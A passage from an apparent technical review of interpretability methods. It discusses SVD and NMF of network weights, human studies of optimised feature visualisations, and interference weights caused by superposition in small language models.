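The sparse terms fit the idea that singular vectors coincide with features, but do not prove it. Franco and colleagues mention that some singular vectors may instead point in directions that many features share. In several heads, the terms that contributed most also had some of the smallest singular values. Most of the work on words and concepts looks only at the first few singular vectors, so it would have missed these terms.

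### Choosing directions by their effect on a task

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, let a training procedure choose the directions instead. They decomposed the query-key and value-output matrices of every head in GPT-2 Small, and both matrices of every MLP layer. They gave each singular direction a number m between 0 and 1, by which they multiplied its singular value, and then searched for the values of m that minimise

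KL + λ Σ m

KL measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, and the sum pushes unneeded directions towards zero. The weights stay fixed. In the value-output and MLP matrices, the procedure replaces the part of a direction that m removes with the value that the direction has on a slightly different text with a different answer, so that later layers still receive normal inputs.

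They tested three tasks: the sentences about Jerry and Mary, predicting a number larger than another number in the text, and choosing between "he" and "she".

| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy before and after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 91% | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Larger number | 95% | Not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 97% | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.86 |

GPT-2 can still do the pronoun task with nearly all directions removed. Ahmad and colleagues also describe the effect on the number task as minimal, but an exact match of 0.33 suggests that it is larger. They report that the chosen directions preserved the predictions much better than the directions with the largest singular values, and better than random ones. So in GPT-2, as in Pythia, a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance for a task. Training the same numbers m on randomly rotated directions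 would test whether the singular vectors are special or the search could have found a small useful set in any basis.

Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at one head in layer 9 that helps to copy the right name. Its seventh direction separates names (average value 3.5) from words for actions (average −4.4). Its 28th direction also responds to names, but more strongly at the first mention than at the second ("Kevin" falls from 5.2 to 2.1). The direction with the largest singular value is again a general one, responding almost exclusively to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. These descriptions come from the directions' values on example sentences, so they can capture roles such as position that a list of words would not reveal.

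Interventions support only some of the descriptions. In the pronoun task, the researchers found directions that favour "he" or "she", and they could reverse the model's choice every time by changing the strength of these directions. They acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction in the layer 9 head causes. They also note that fixed singular vectors may be the wrong axes for some computations, and that they studied only one small model.

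### MLP matrices and single units

In an MLP layer, a singular pair of the input matrix produces a pattern over the hidden units, which the nonlinear function can then distort. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, nevertheless describe MLP matrices as collections of "detector-effector units". In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input, and a coupled vector determines what the unit contributes to the output. They also estimate each unit's direct contribution to a prediction.

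On the GPT-2 family, their method found the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a sparse autoencoder or a similar network. This speedup is plausible because an SVD needs no training. The singular vectors may still be less interpretable than the directions of a sparse autoencoder, which can outnumber the layer's dimensions and don't have to be perpendicular.

Manvi and Tajreen compared singular vectors with single units. Each column of the MLP output matrix is the direction that one hidden unit writes to the residual stream. They ran the model on real text, measured the share of the layer's output that lies along a direction, and subtracted the share for a random direction. They tried the SVD of the whole matrix and a separate SVD for each block, or tile, of up to 512 columns. The table gives the average share per direction for the MLP output matrix.

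| Layer | SVD of each tile | SVD of the whole matrix | Single columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

The singular vectors of the whole matrix usually account for more of the output than single units do, though not in layer 12. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that one SVD summarises the matrix badly and that tiles are better, but their comparison is biased towards tiles. The matrix has 9,216 columns, so their default of two directions per tile gives 36 directions. Directions from a single SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the output can't total more than 1, and the average share can't exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different tiles can overlap, and several tiles may give the same dominant direction, which is then counted several times.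 Averages above 0.1 are possible only if this happens.

They also report that their directions passed every test in all 182 matrices they examined. But they set the criteria themselves, and a rank correlation of 0.05 between the readout and the actual effect was enough to pass. They do not name the directions or claim to replace sparse autoencoders for finding concepts. Accounting for a large share of the output is also not evidence that a direction is meaningful, since the strongest directions in GPT-2 represented common tokens or the start of the text.

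## Whether an optimised image shows what a direction responds to

Researchers usually label a direction in an image network with an optimised image instead of a list of words. The image is optimised only for the strongest possible response, so using it as a label assumes that it also shows what the direction responds to in ordinary photographs. Several groups have tested this assumption, mostly on single units.

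### What a label requires

An optimised image can label a direction only if it excites the whole direction, the photographs that excite the direction also contain what the image shows, and readers can recognise it.

Gradient ascent may seem to guarantee a strong response, but a factor usually combines many units, and the image may excite only some of them. Take v = (1,1). An image that produces the activations (10,0) has a response of 10, while one that produces (4,4) has a response of 8. The search prefers the first image, which shows nothing of what the second unit detects. One can instead maximise

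(v · h) / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This gives 1 for (10,0) and about 1.4 for (4,4). *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses this objective for directions that represent named concepts. It ignores the strength of the response, however, so a faint image with activations (0.1,0.1) scores as well as (4,4).

An optimised image can also excite the direction strongly but have little in common with the photographs that do so. Suppose dogs excite a direction in one photograph in ten and wheels in one in a thousand, but an image filled with wheels can reach a response of 50 and one filled with dogs only 20. The search returns wheels, although dogs cause nearly all the activity in photographs. Praggastis and colleagues warned that a search that adds up the response over all positions may also turn a compact object into a diffuse texture.

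A viewer can mistake a texture for a familiar object, as with the fur detector whose first image suggested dogs' heads. Images that produce a stronger response are also not necessarily easier to recognise. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper recommends choosing among several runs by eye. This gives clearer pictures, but a person who expects a face will tend to choose the image that looks most like one.

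### What else determines the image

At each step of the search, the change to the image follows the gradient

∇ₓ(v · h(x)) = J(x)ᵀv

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the layer's activations with respect to the pixels. The weight factor supplies only v. All the earlier layers determine J(x), so the same factor would give a different picture if the layers before it had learned different features. Only in the first layer, where the inputs are the pixels themselves, does v alone form a picture.

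This also limits what one can learn from a picture of an output direction. For an SVD, uᵣᵀW = σᵣvᵣᵀ, so before the ReLU

uᵣ · (W h + b) = σᵣ(vᵣ · h) + uᵣ · b

The last term does not depend on the image, so the same image is best for both the input and output directions, and showing one for each adds no information. After the ReLU the best images can differ, but then the response of the output direction also depends on the other factors and on b.

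The picture also depends on the image prior, the constraints that keep the search close to natural-looking images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases. Optimising the same direction under two priors can help show which parts of the picture come from the prior.

### Whether the images help people predict a unit

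If an optimised image explains a unit, a person who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs excite the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed participants nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it least. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought excited the channel more, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

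The ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images. With photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72 per cent of the time with optimised images and 91 per cent with photographs. People who knew about such networks did no better than those who did not. Participants also did better with photographs for channels that earlier researchers had picked out as especially interpretable.

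When participants saw only one strongly exciting image, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent for an optimised image and 73 per cent for a photograph. This condition is closest to the usual display of a weight factor, which has a single image.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. This seems right, but a participant could still match photographs by general resemblance without knowing which part activates the unit. Optimised images are supposed to be better at showing whether that part is, for example, the dog or the tennis ball.

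Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could identify which part of an image excites a channel. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

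| Images shown beforehand | Choosing between photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between covered areas (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50 | 60 |
| Optimised images | 82 | 67–68 |
| Photographs | 92 | 66–67 |
| Both kinds | Not tested | 66–67 |

Optimised images helped participants more than having no images, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered, which required no knowledge of the channel, gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness does not explain the result. The squares were all the same size, though, and may often have covered more or less than the relevant feature.

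The experiment also tested two common replies to criticism of feature visualisation. The first is to optimise several different images for each unit, as for the fur detector, but the participants had already seen nine such images. The second is to show photographs beside the optimised images, but a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images did not improve accuracy.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses across 767 units. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Optimised images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary counterpart, though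 they were still far less helpful than photographs. This improvement fits the idea that adversarial patterns contaminate the search.

They also made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing photographs near the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation instead of the most extreme ones. This small change reduced accuracy almost to chance with optimised images and sharply with photographs. The optimised images may therefore show only a unit's strongest responses, which are a small part of its behaviour. Researchers had originally tuned the visualisation method for InceptionV1, so some of its weakness on other networks may come from poor settings. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the most important settings for each network but could not revisit all of them.

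### Different paths to the same unit

An optimised image and a photograph may excite the same unit for different reasons. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit represents a known class. For each earlier layer, they compared the activations from an image optimised for a class with those from photographs of that class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, rescaled so that, on average, two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0.

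In roughly the first two thirds of the network, optimised images scored close to 0. In these layers, an image optimised for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference is expected because photographs of a class also share backgrounds and ordinary lighting, which an optimised image need not include. But the low scores extend to middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain those parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes photographs. They tested only images optimised for the last layer, which involves the whole network. The problem could be smaller for a factor in an early layer. One could run the same check on a weight factor by comparing its optimised image with the photographs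 that activate it most.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images are misleading but its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### What the most extreme images can establish

According to a theorem in the same paper, no improvement in the search could make the method reliable in general. Let f(x) be a unit's response to an image x, with pixel values and responses both scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose a reader knows which images give the highest and lowest responses, and what those two responses are. If the reader guesses that every other image gives a response halfway between the two, the guess can never be wrong by more than half the difference between them.

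By the theorem, no method of predicting f from its extremes can guarantee a largest error below half the range, because for any method there is another function with the same extremes on which its largest error is at least that big. This holds even if the reader knows that f is a trained neural network or is made of linear pieces.

A single input is enough to see why. The functions

f(x) = x and g(x) = max(0, 10x − 9)

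both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. At x = 0.8, f gives 0.8 and g gives 0. An optimised image shows only what happens at x = 1.

When a direction responds to several inputs, its optimised image doesn't show how strongly it responds to each one, even if the response is linear. Suppose x₁ measures windows and x₂ measures wheels, and two directions respond with 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both responses are highest when windows and wheels are fully present, so the two directions have the same optimised image. Given windows alone, however, the first responds with 0.9 and the second with 0.1. For a weight factor, the entries of v can show this difference if the reader knows what each channel detects, so it makes sense to print the largest entries beside the image.

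The theorem is about worst-case guarantees. Its errors include those on every possible image, even noise that no camera would produce, and training might rarely produce the alternative function. It also assumes that the reader has no other evidence. Participants in the human studies predicted unit responses better than chance, so the images carry some information. A reader who knows that the response changes only slowly as the image changes can also do better, because images close to the optimised one must then give high responses too.

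Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as example photographs. The study of high-low frequency detectors did this by adding tuning curves, which also show weak responses.

### Better image priors

Another response to the poor results is to improve the images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the usual method puts far too much fine detail into images for a modern vision transformer. Their method, MACO, starts from the fact that any image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude r, which sets its strength, and a phase φ, which sets the position of its peaks. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

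maximise v · h(x) over φ, with x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so the search can still produce recognisable shapes but cannot fill the image with fine noise. The program also crops the image at random and adds some noise at each step.

These constraints reduce the response. For a unit in the output layer of FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the average score was 5.1 with the full method. It rose to 11.7 without the cropping, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, but the images then looked less like real photographs of the class. Choosing a prior therefore means balancing how strongly the image excites the unit against how closely it resembles what the network normally receives.

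The researchers gave 174 people the task with covered areas, using output units of three networks. Participants did better with MACO images than with images from the older method, which did not help significantly more than having no images. The study had no condition with example photographs, so it does not show whether MACO closes the gap that the earlier experiments found. Output units also represent familiar classes, so a person who recognises a shark in the picture can use what they know about sharks, whereas a factor in a hidden layer may not match anything people have a name for.

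Other image classifiers recognised the class in MACO images more often than in the older ones. For images made with a standard vision transformer, their accuracy was 48 to 84 per cent on MACO images and 25 to 62 per cent on the older ones. This suggests that MACO images contain real features of the class, but that is not clearly an advantage for explaining one particular network. If that network relies on an odd shortcut, an accurate image should show the shortcut, and other networks might not recognise the class from it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images need not be good explanations, and that showing a misleading feature may require an image unlike any photograph.

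*VITAL* (2025) relies even more heavily on real images. It makes the internal activations of the optimised image match the statistics of reference photographs. In a study with 58 participants, its pictures received about ten times as many high ratings as those from other methods. The researchers point out that one rating task revealed what the picture was supposed to show by giving participants the class name. The reference photographs also supply some of the content, so a clear picture may partly reflect which photographs were chosen.

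### Directions instead of single units

No known study has tested whether people can use optimised images of weight factors to predict what excites those factors. The experiments above used single channels or output units, and their results may not apply to other directions. In the rotation test described earlier, *Network Dissection* (2017) found that channels matched human concepts steadily less as the rotation grew. A weight factor is not a randomly rotated channel, so it could be easier or harder to interpret than a single channel.

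*Probing the Probes* shows optimised images for directions derived from activations that represent concepts such as cars, boats and horses, and reports that the images agree with typical photographs. The researchers knew in advance which concept each direction was meant to represent, which is rarely true of a weight factor. Fel and colleagues used NMF to find directions in a classifier's activations and displayed a MACO image for each, beside patches of photographs that activated it, but did not test these images on people.

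*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment on directions that sparse autoencoders found in six vision transformers. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image, or described the feature in their own words. They saw a visualisation, example photographs and heat maps together, so the experiment cannot show how much the visualisation contributed.

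The two-photograph task would need little change for weight factors, since v · h determines the correct answer for a factor just as the activation does for a unit. The comparison should include random directions as well as single units, because random directions often look interpretable too.

### A network whose optimised images showed nothing

For some networks, the search produces no usable image. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a convolutional network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Beyond the first layer, the network's optimised images were "featureless clouds of color". The researchers changed the random shifts, penalised extreme colours, tried other objectives, optimised for NMF directions instead of single channels, and retrained the network on a version of the game with more varied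 graphics, but none of this noticeably improved the images.

"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that playing CoinRun may require little visual ability. The network can use a shortcut, identifying an object from a small arrangement of pixels. This works on the game's few graphics but behaves unpredictably on other images. Gradient ascent searches among all possible images, where almost anything might trigger the shortcut.

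This is part of a broader idea they call the diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features tend to arise only if the training data are varied enough at the relevant level. CoinRun generates a new arrangement of objects for each level, and the clearest features were those that detected objects. When the researchers trained the network on only 100 levels, they could interpret far fewer features. However, they rated the features themselves and could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. They consider the hypothesis "highly unproven", and the more varied graphics did not improve the images, which is some evidence against it.

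Example images worked where optimisation had failed. The researchers recorded a few thousand game screens and applied NMF to one layer's activations on them. For each factor, they displayed the patches of the screens that activated it most. Many of the 16 factors had a clear subject, such as coins or the left edge of a box, though one seemed to respond to either buzzsaws or platforms. Choosing examples separately for each position on the screen showed that the coin factor also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which the game uses to show the character's speed. The ordinary examples could miss this response.

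They then tested their labels by changing the weights. For this they used directions from NMF of the attributions, most of which were close to single channels. To remove a direction v, they replaced each matrix W of the next layer's weights with

W(I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²)

so that activity along v no longer had any effect on that layer. Over 10,000 levels, removing the buzzsaw direction increased the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to other obstacles hardly changed. The label had correctly predicted what the network would stop avoiding. But when the researchers left the weights alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the network lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them, so it must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that this direction did not capture.

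## Large weights that do not help the network

SVD ranks factors by their singular values, NMF uses its few factors mainly to reproduce the largest entries, and a reader trying to explain a unit usually starts with its largest weights. All of this assumes that large weights matter most. Earlier results cast doubt on this. In GPT-2, for example, the singular directions that best preserved performance on a task were not those with the largest singular values. A large weight may also have no effect on the output, or make it worse. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, can produce such weights even in a well-trained network.

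### How superposition creates unwanted weights

Suppose a network has to pass three features through a layer with two dimensions and recover each of them on the other side. Ideally each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the others. No two-dimensional layer can do this, because the ideal weights form a matrix of rank 3. If the features lie 120 degrees apart in the plane, as in the earlier example, the weight from one feature to another is the dot product of their directions:

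| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Unlike the weights of 1, the weights of −0.5 are unintended, and they do harm only when features occur together. The network would work better without them, but removing them would require a third dimension.

The nine numbers in the table are virtual weights, which are computed rather than stored in any array. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines the virtual weight between two features as bᵀWa, where a is the direction of the earlier feature, b is the direction of the later one, and W is the weight matrix between them. In a transformer, it is often the dot product of the direction that one component writes to the residual stream and the direction that another reads from it.

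Suppose W contains intended connections of strength T₁ from a₁ to b₁, T₂ from a₂ to b₂, and so on. The virtual weight from aᵢ to bⱼ is then

Σₖ Tₖ (bⱼ · bₖ)(aₖ · aᵢ)

Every intended connection contributes to every virtual weight unless the feature directions are perpendicular. For example, if each side has three features 120 degrees apart and the only intended connection runs from a₁ to b₁ with strength 1, the virtual weight from a₂ to b₁ is −0.5, and the one from a₂ to b₂ is (−0.5)(−0.5) = 0.25. Someone who found the 0.25 weight could easily mistake it for a weak but intended connection.

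An interference weight is a virtual weight between interpretable components that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compares two ways to make this definition precise. One is to subtract the ideal weights from the actual ones and call the difference interference. The other is to remove each weight and see whether the loss gets worse. These can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.8, the first method gives an interference of −0.2, while the second counts the whole 0.8 as a useful weight. Only the second method can be used when the ideal weights are unknown.

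The researchers trained small networks to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2 per cent of the time. They then trained a second network from a different random start and compared the virtual weights. The intended weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the unintended weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Useful and useless weights overlap in size in real language models, which makes them harder to separate than in the toy model. To reproduce this overlap, the researchers trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to apply a random matrix instead of copying its input. They tried to find the useful weights with several measures that are easy to compute, including size, average contribution and how often a weight has any effect. These measures were better at preserving most of the total benefit than at finding every useful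 weight. Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of its claims.

Features that never occur together can have especially large unintended weights between them. In another toy network, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. A negative weight to an output that should be zero has no effect after the ReLU, so reducing it during training would do little to lower the loss.

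An unintended weight can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, an overlap between their directions can reinforce the signal. If wheels usually appear with windows, a positive weight from wheels to the output for windows will often be right. So whether a weight is interference depends on the data as well as the feature directions.

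### Writing out every virtual weight of a language model

In the toy networks, the researchers knew which weights were intended. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies interference in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code, where nobody knows this in advance. The model has about 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its single layer has four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 hidden units. The researchers left out normalisation so that every path through the residual stream would be a fixed product of matrices.

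The hidden units of an MLP are often polysemantic, so the researchers replaced them with the features of a transcoder. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back. The researchers' transcoder has 4,096 features. Its predictions are imperfect, so they added the remaining error as a separate term, which let the expanded model reproduce the original model's output exactly.

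They then calculated a separate weight for every pair of components that interact. On the input side there are 5,120 components, one for each token in the vocabulary and one for each of the 1,024 positions in a text. The sizes of the six groups follow from these numbers:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to the score of a next token | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 |
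| Transcoder feature to the score of a next token | 16.8 |
| Earlier token or position, through one of four heads, to the score of a next token | 83.9 |
| Earlier token or position, through one of four heads, to a transcoder feature | 83.9 |
| Query to key, in one of four heads | 104.9 |
| Total | 331.4 |

The expansion therefore turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, which cannot vary independently. For example, the 21 million weights from tokens and positions to next tokens form a matrix of rank at most 256. If training adjusts a token's vector to correct one connection, it also changes that token's weights to many other tokens.

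### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight affects the model's output, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the model's predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that acts directly on the score of one next token, it is

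½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the token is almost impossible or almost certain, because a small change in its score then hardly affects the probabilities.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight. It is positive for a weight that improves the predictions and negative for one that makes them worse. The loss at each position is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a weight that acts directly on a token's score, removing it changes the loss by

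log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if that token is the correct one

The following invented examples show how much the two measures can differ from the size of a weight. All three assume s = 1.

| Weight | Model's probability for the token | How often the token is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% of the time | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 10% of the time | 0.105 | −0.110 |
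| 3 | 0.0001 | Never | 0.0005 | −0.0001 |

The largest weight has the least effect, because its token remains very unlikely with or without the weight. The first two weights have effects of equal size, but one helps the network and the other harms it.

The researchers could estimate effectiveness for every virtual weight, over about 537 million tokens of text, because it takes relatively little compute. Helpfulness takes much more compute for weights that act on attention or on transcoder features. Determining the sign of a weight's helpfulness also takes a lot of data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The researchers therefore measured helpfulness on selected components and on random samples of weights.

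### From "IN" to "utions"

One text in the training data contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

The large weight from "IN" to "utions" has an effectiveness about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". The other paths through the model lower the score of "utions" so much that the large weight hardly matters. When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the top tokens were all plausible continuations in capitals. The example does not depend on the quality of the transcoder, because the weight connects one token directly to another.

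The same prediction shows why labelling a component by its top words can mislead. The network predicted "E" because all three paths gave it a fairly high score, though none ranked it first. The top token was "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. Lists of top words like those made for GPT-2's singular vectors would have missed "E".

In other components of the model, the largest weights are sometimes the right ones to read. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights raise the scores of the Chinese full stop and of bytes that begin Chinese characters, while its largest negative weights lower the scores of tokens such as "European". These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness barely changes the list. But another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, and its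 largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

Large weights can also mislead because they cancel. For example, one feature is active on line breaks in code, and its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The same positions have almost exactly the opposite effect through attention, so the sum of the two contributions is nearly constant. The important weights are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. Attention supplies the input that activates the feature, and these negative weights prevent it from becoming active on anything but a line break. Someone who factored only the direct weights might conclude that the feature depends on position.

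### How many weights the model needs

Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Effectiveness separates them better than size does, but only at the highest values. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each of the six groups the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

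The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. For comparison, the trained model's loss of 3.38 is 4.94 nats below that of uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights first, instead of the least effective, raised the loss far more at every stage.

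Even with 15 per cent of the virtual weights, the model is too large for a person to read. It has about 50 million weights, many times the number of parameters in the original. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent, roughly the original number of parameters, performance was much worse.

The results for helpfulness are similar. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness and 12.7 per cent were dead, meaning they had no effect. Many of the others had helpfulness too close to zero to classify with confidence, but tens of per cent were clearly helpful. However, the most helpful 2.43 per cent of all weights accounted for 90 per cent of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6 per cent accounted for 99 per cent. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could have a different effect.

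In the sample, the harmful weights did about a thirteenth as much total harm as the helpful weights did good. Interference in this model is therefore a bigger problem for interpreting the weights than for the model's performance.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. The model was tiny, its loss was still falling when training ended, and some of its transcoder features were polysemantic. The same group had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had not measured how these weights affect the loss. A weight that is irrelevant on ordinary text may also still matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. If so, removing them could hide part of how a model fails.

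### What follows for SVD and NMF

These experiments scored individual weights rather than factors, so applying their results to SVD and NMF is an inference. Both methods minimise the squared error of the weights without using the data, so they cannot distinguish an intended weight from an unintended one of the same size. In the table for three features, the squared weights add up to 4.5, and the six unintended weights contribute 1.5 of that. Two SVD factors reproduce the matrix perfectly, so a third of the "variance explained" is interference.

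The share grows with the amount of superposition. Suppose n features have directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and let G be the matrix of their dot products. G has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to n, so the squares of its entries add up to at least n²/m. The intended weights contribute only n to this total. The unintended share is therefore at least

1 − m/n

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is 80 per cent. A typical unintended weight is only about 0.2, against 1 for an intended one, so a reader looking at individual weights could tell them apart. But a method that minimises the total squared error would mainly fit the unintended weights.

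Factoring may still help in some cases, because a factor combines many weights, so unrelated interference could partly average out while a pattern common to many units adds up. Interference differed between toy networks trained from different starting points, so a factor that reappears in several networks, as the high-frequency and low-frequency factors did, is less likely to be interference. One could test directly whether a factor σuvᵀ is interference by removing it and measuring the change in both the output and the loss. Ahmad and colleagues selected singular directions by their effect on GPT-2's output, which corresponds to effectiveness but does not show whether the directions were helpful.

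### The long tail of small weights

Choosing the largest weights can also leave out useful small ones. *Visualizing Weights* suggested that, because units can be polysemantic, the long tail of small weights might hide "a very important and subtle story". For example, InceptionV1's car signal passes through many units that mainly detect dogs, and none of the weights that carry it needs to be large. In the tiny language model, pruning by size did much more damage than pruning by effectiveness, so some of the small weights must have been important.

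SVD handles this problem better than picking individual weights does. A hundred weights of 0.1 have the same sum of squares as one weight of 1. If the hundred weights connect a hundred units to the same output, SVD gives a factor with the same singular value in both cases, whereas someone looking for large weights would miss the hundred small ones. SVD can therefore pick up a signal spread over many units, but it picks up interference in the same way.

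### Reading the weights between transcoder features

If weights between ordinary units are hard to interpret, researchers can look for units whose weights are easier to read, such as transcoder features. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes WeightLens, a method that labels these features mainly from weights, and applies it to GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

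To label a feature, WeightLens multiplies the feature's reading direction by the embedding of every token. It keeps only tokens whose weights are at least 4 standard deviations from the average in GPT-2, and 4.5 in the other two models. It also looks for features in earlier layers with unusually large weights to this one, using a threshold of 3, and adds the tokens from their labels. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token and drops those that do not activate the feature. The feature's writing direction can supply a second list, of the tokens that the feature promotes.

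The check makes this method more reliable than a list of the largest weights, because a token with a large but irrelevant weight to a feature will usually fail it. But the researchers say they cannot check the list of promoted tokens in the same way, so a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions" could stay on that list if its weight were extreme enough. The method also assumes that only outliers are meaningful, so it leaves the long tail unexplained.

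Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that WeightLens's labels are as good as or better than those of existing methods for features that depend on particular tokens. Many other features depend on context, so no list of tokens is reliable for them. For these features, the researchers use a second method, CircuitLens, which needs the features' activations on a dataset. WeightLens needs no dataset to write a label, but someone must first train the transcoder on the model's activations.

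A different choice of components might reduce the number of weights much further. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* suggests grouping tokens by language or part of speech. Suppose that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can come before any of 1,000 that begin one. The rule takes a million weights if each pair of tokens has its own weight. With one component for each group, it takes 2,000 weights to assign the tokens to their groups and one to connect the groups. This is also dimensionality reduction, though a useful grouping would have to preserve the helpful weights, not just the large ones.

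### Training with most weights at zero

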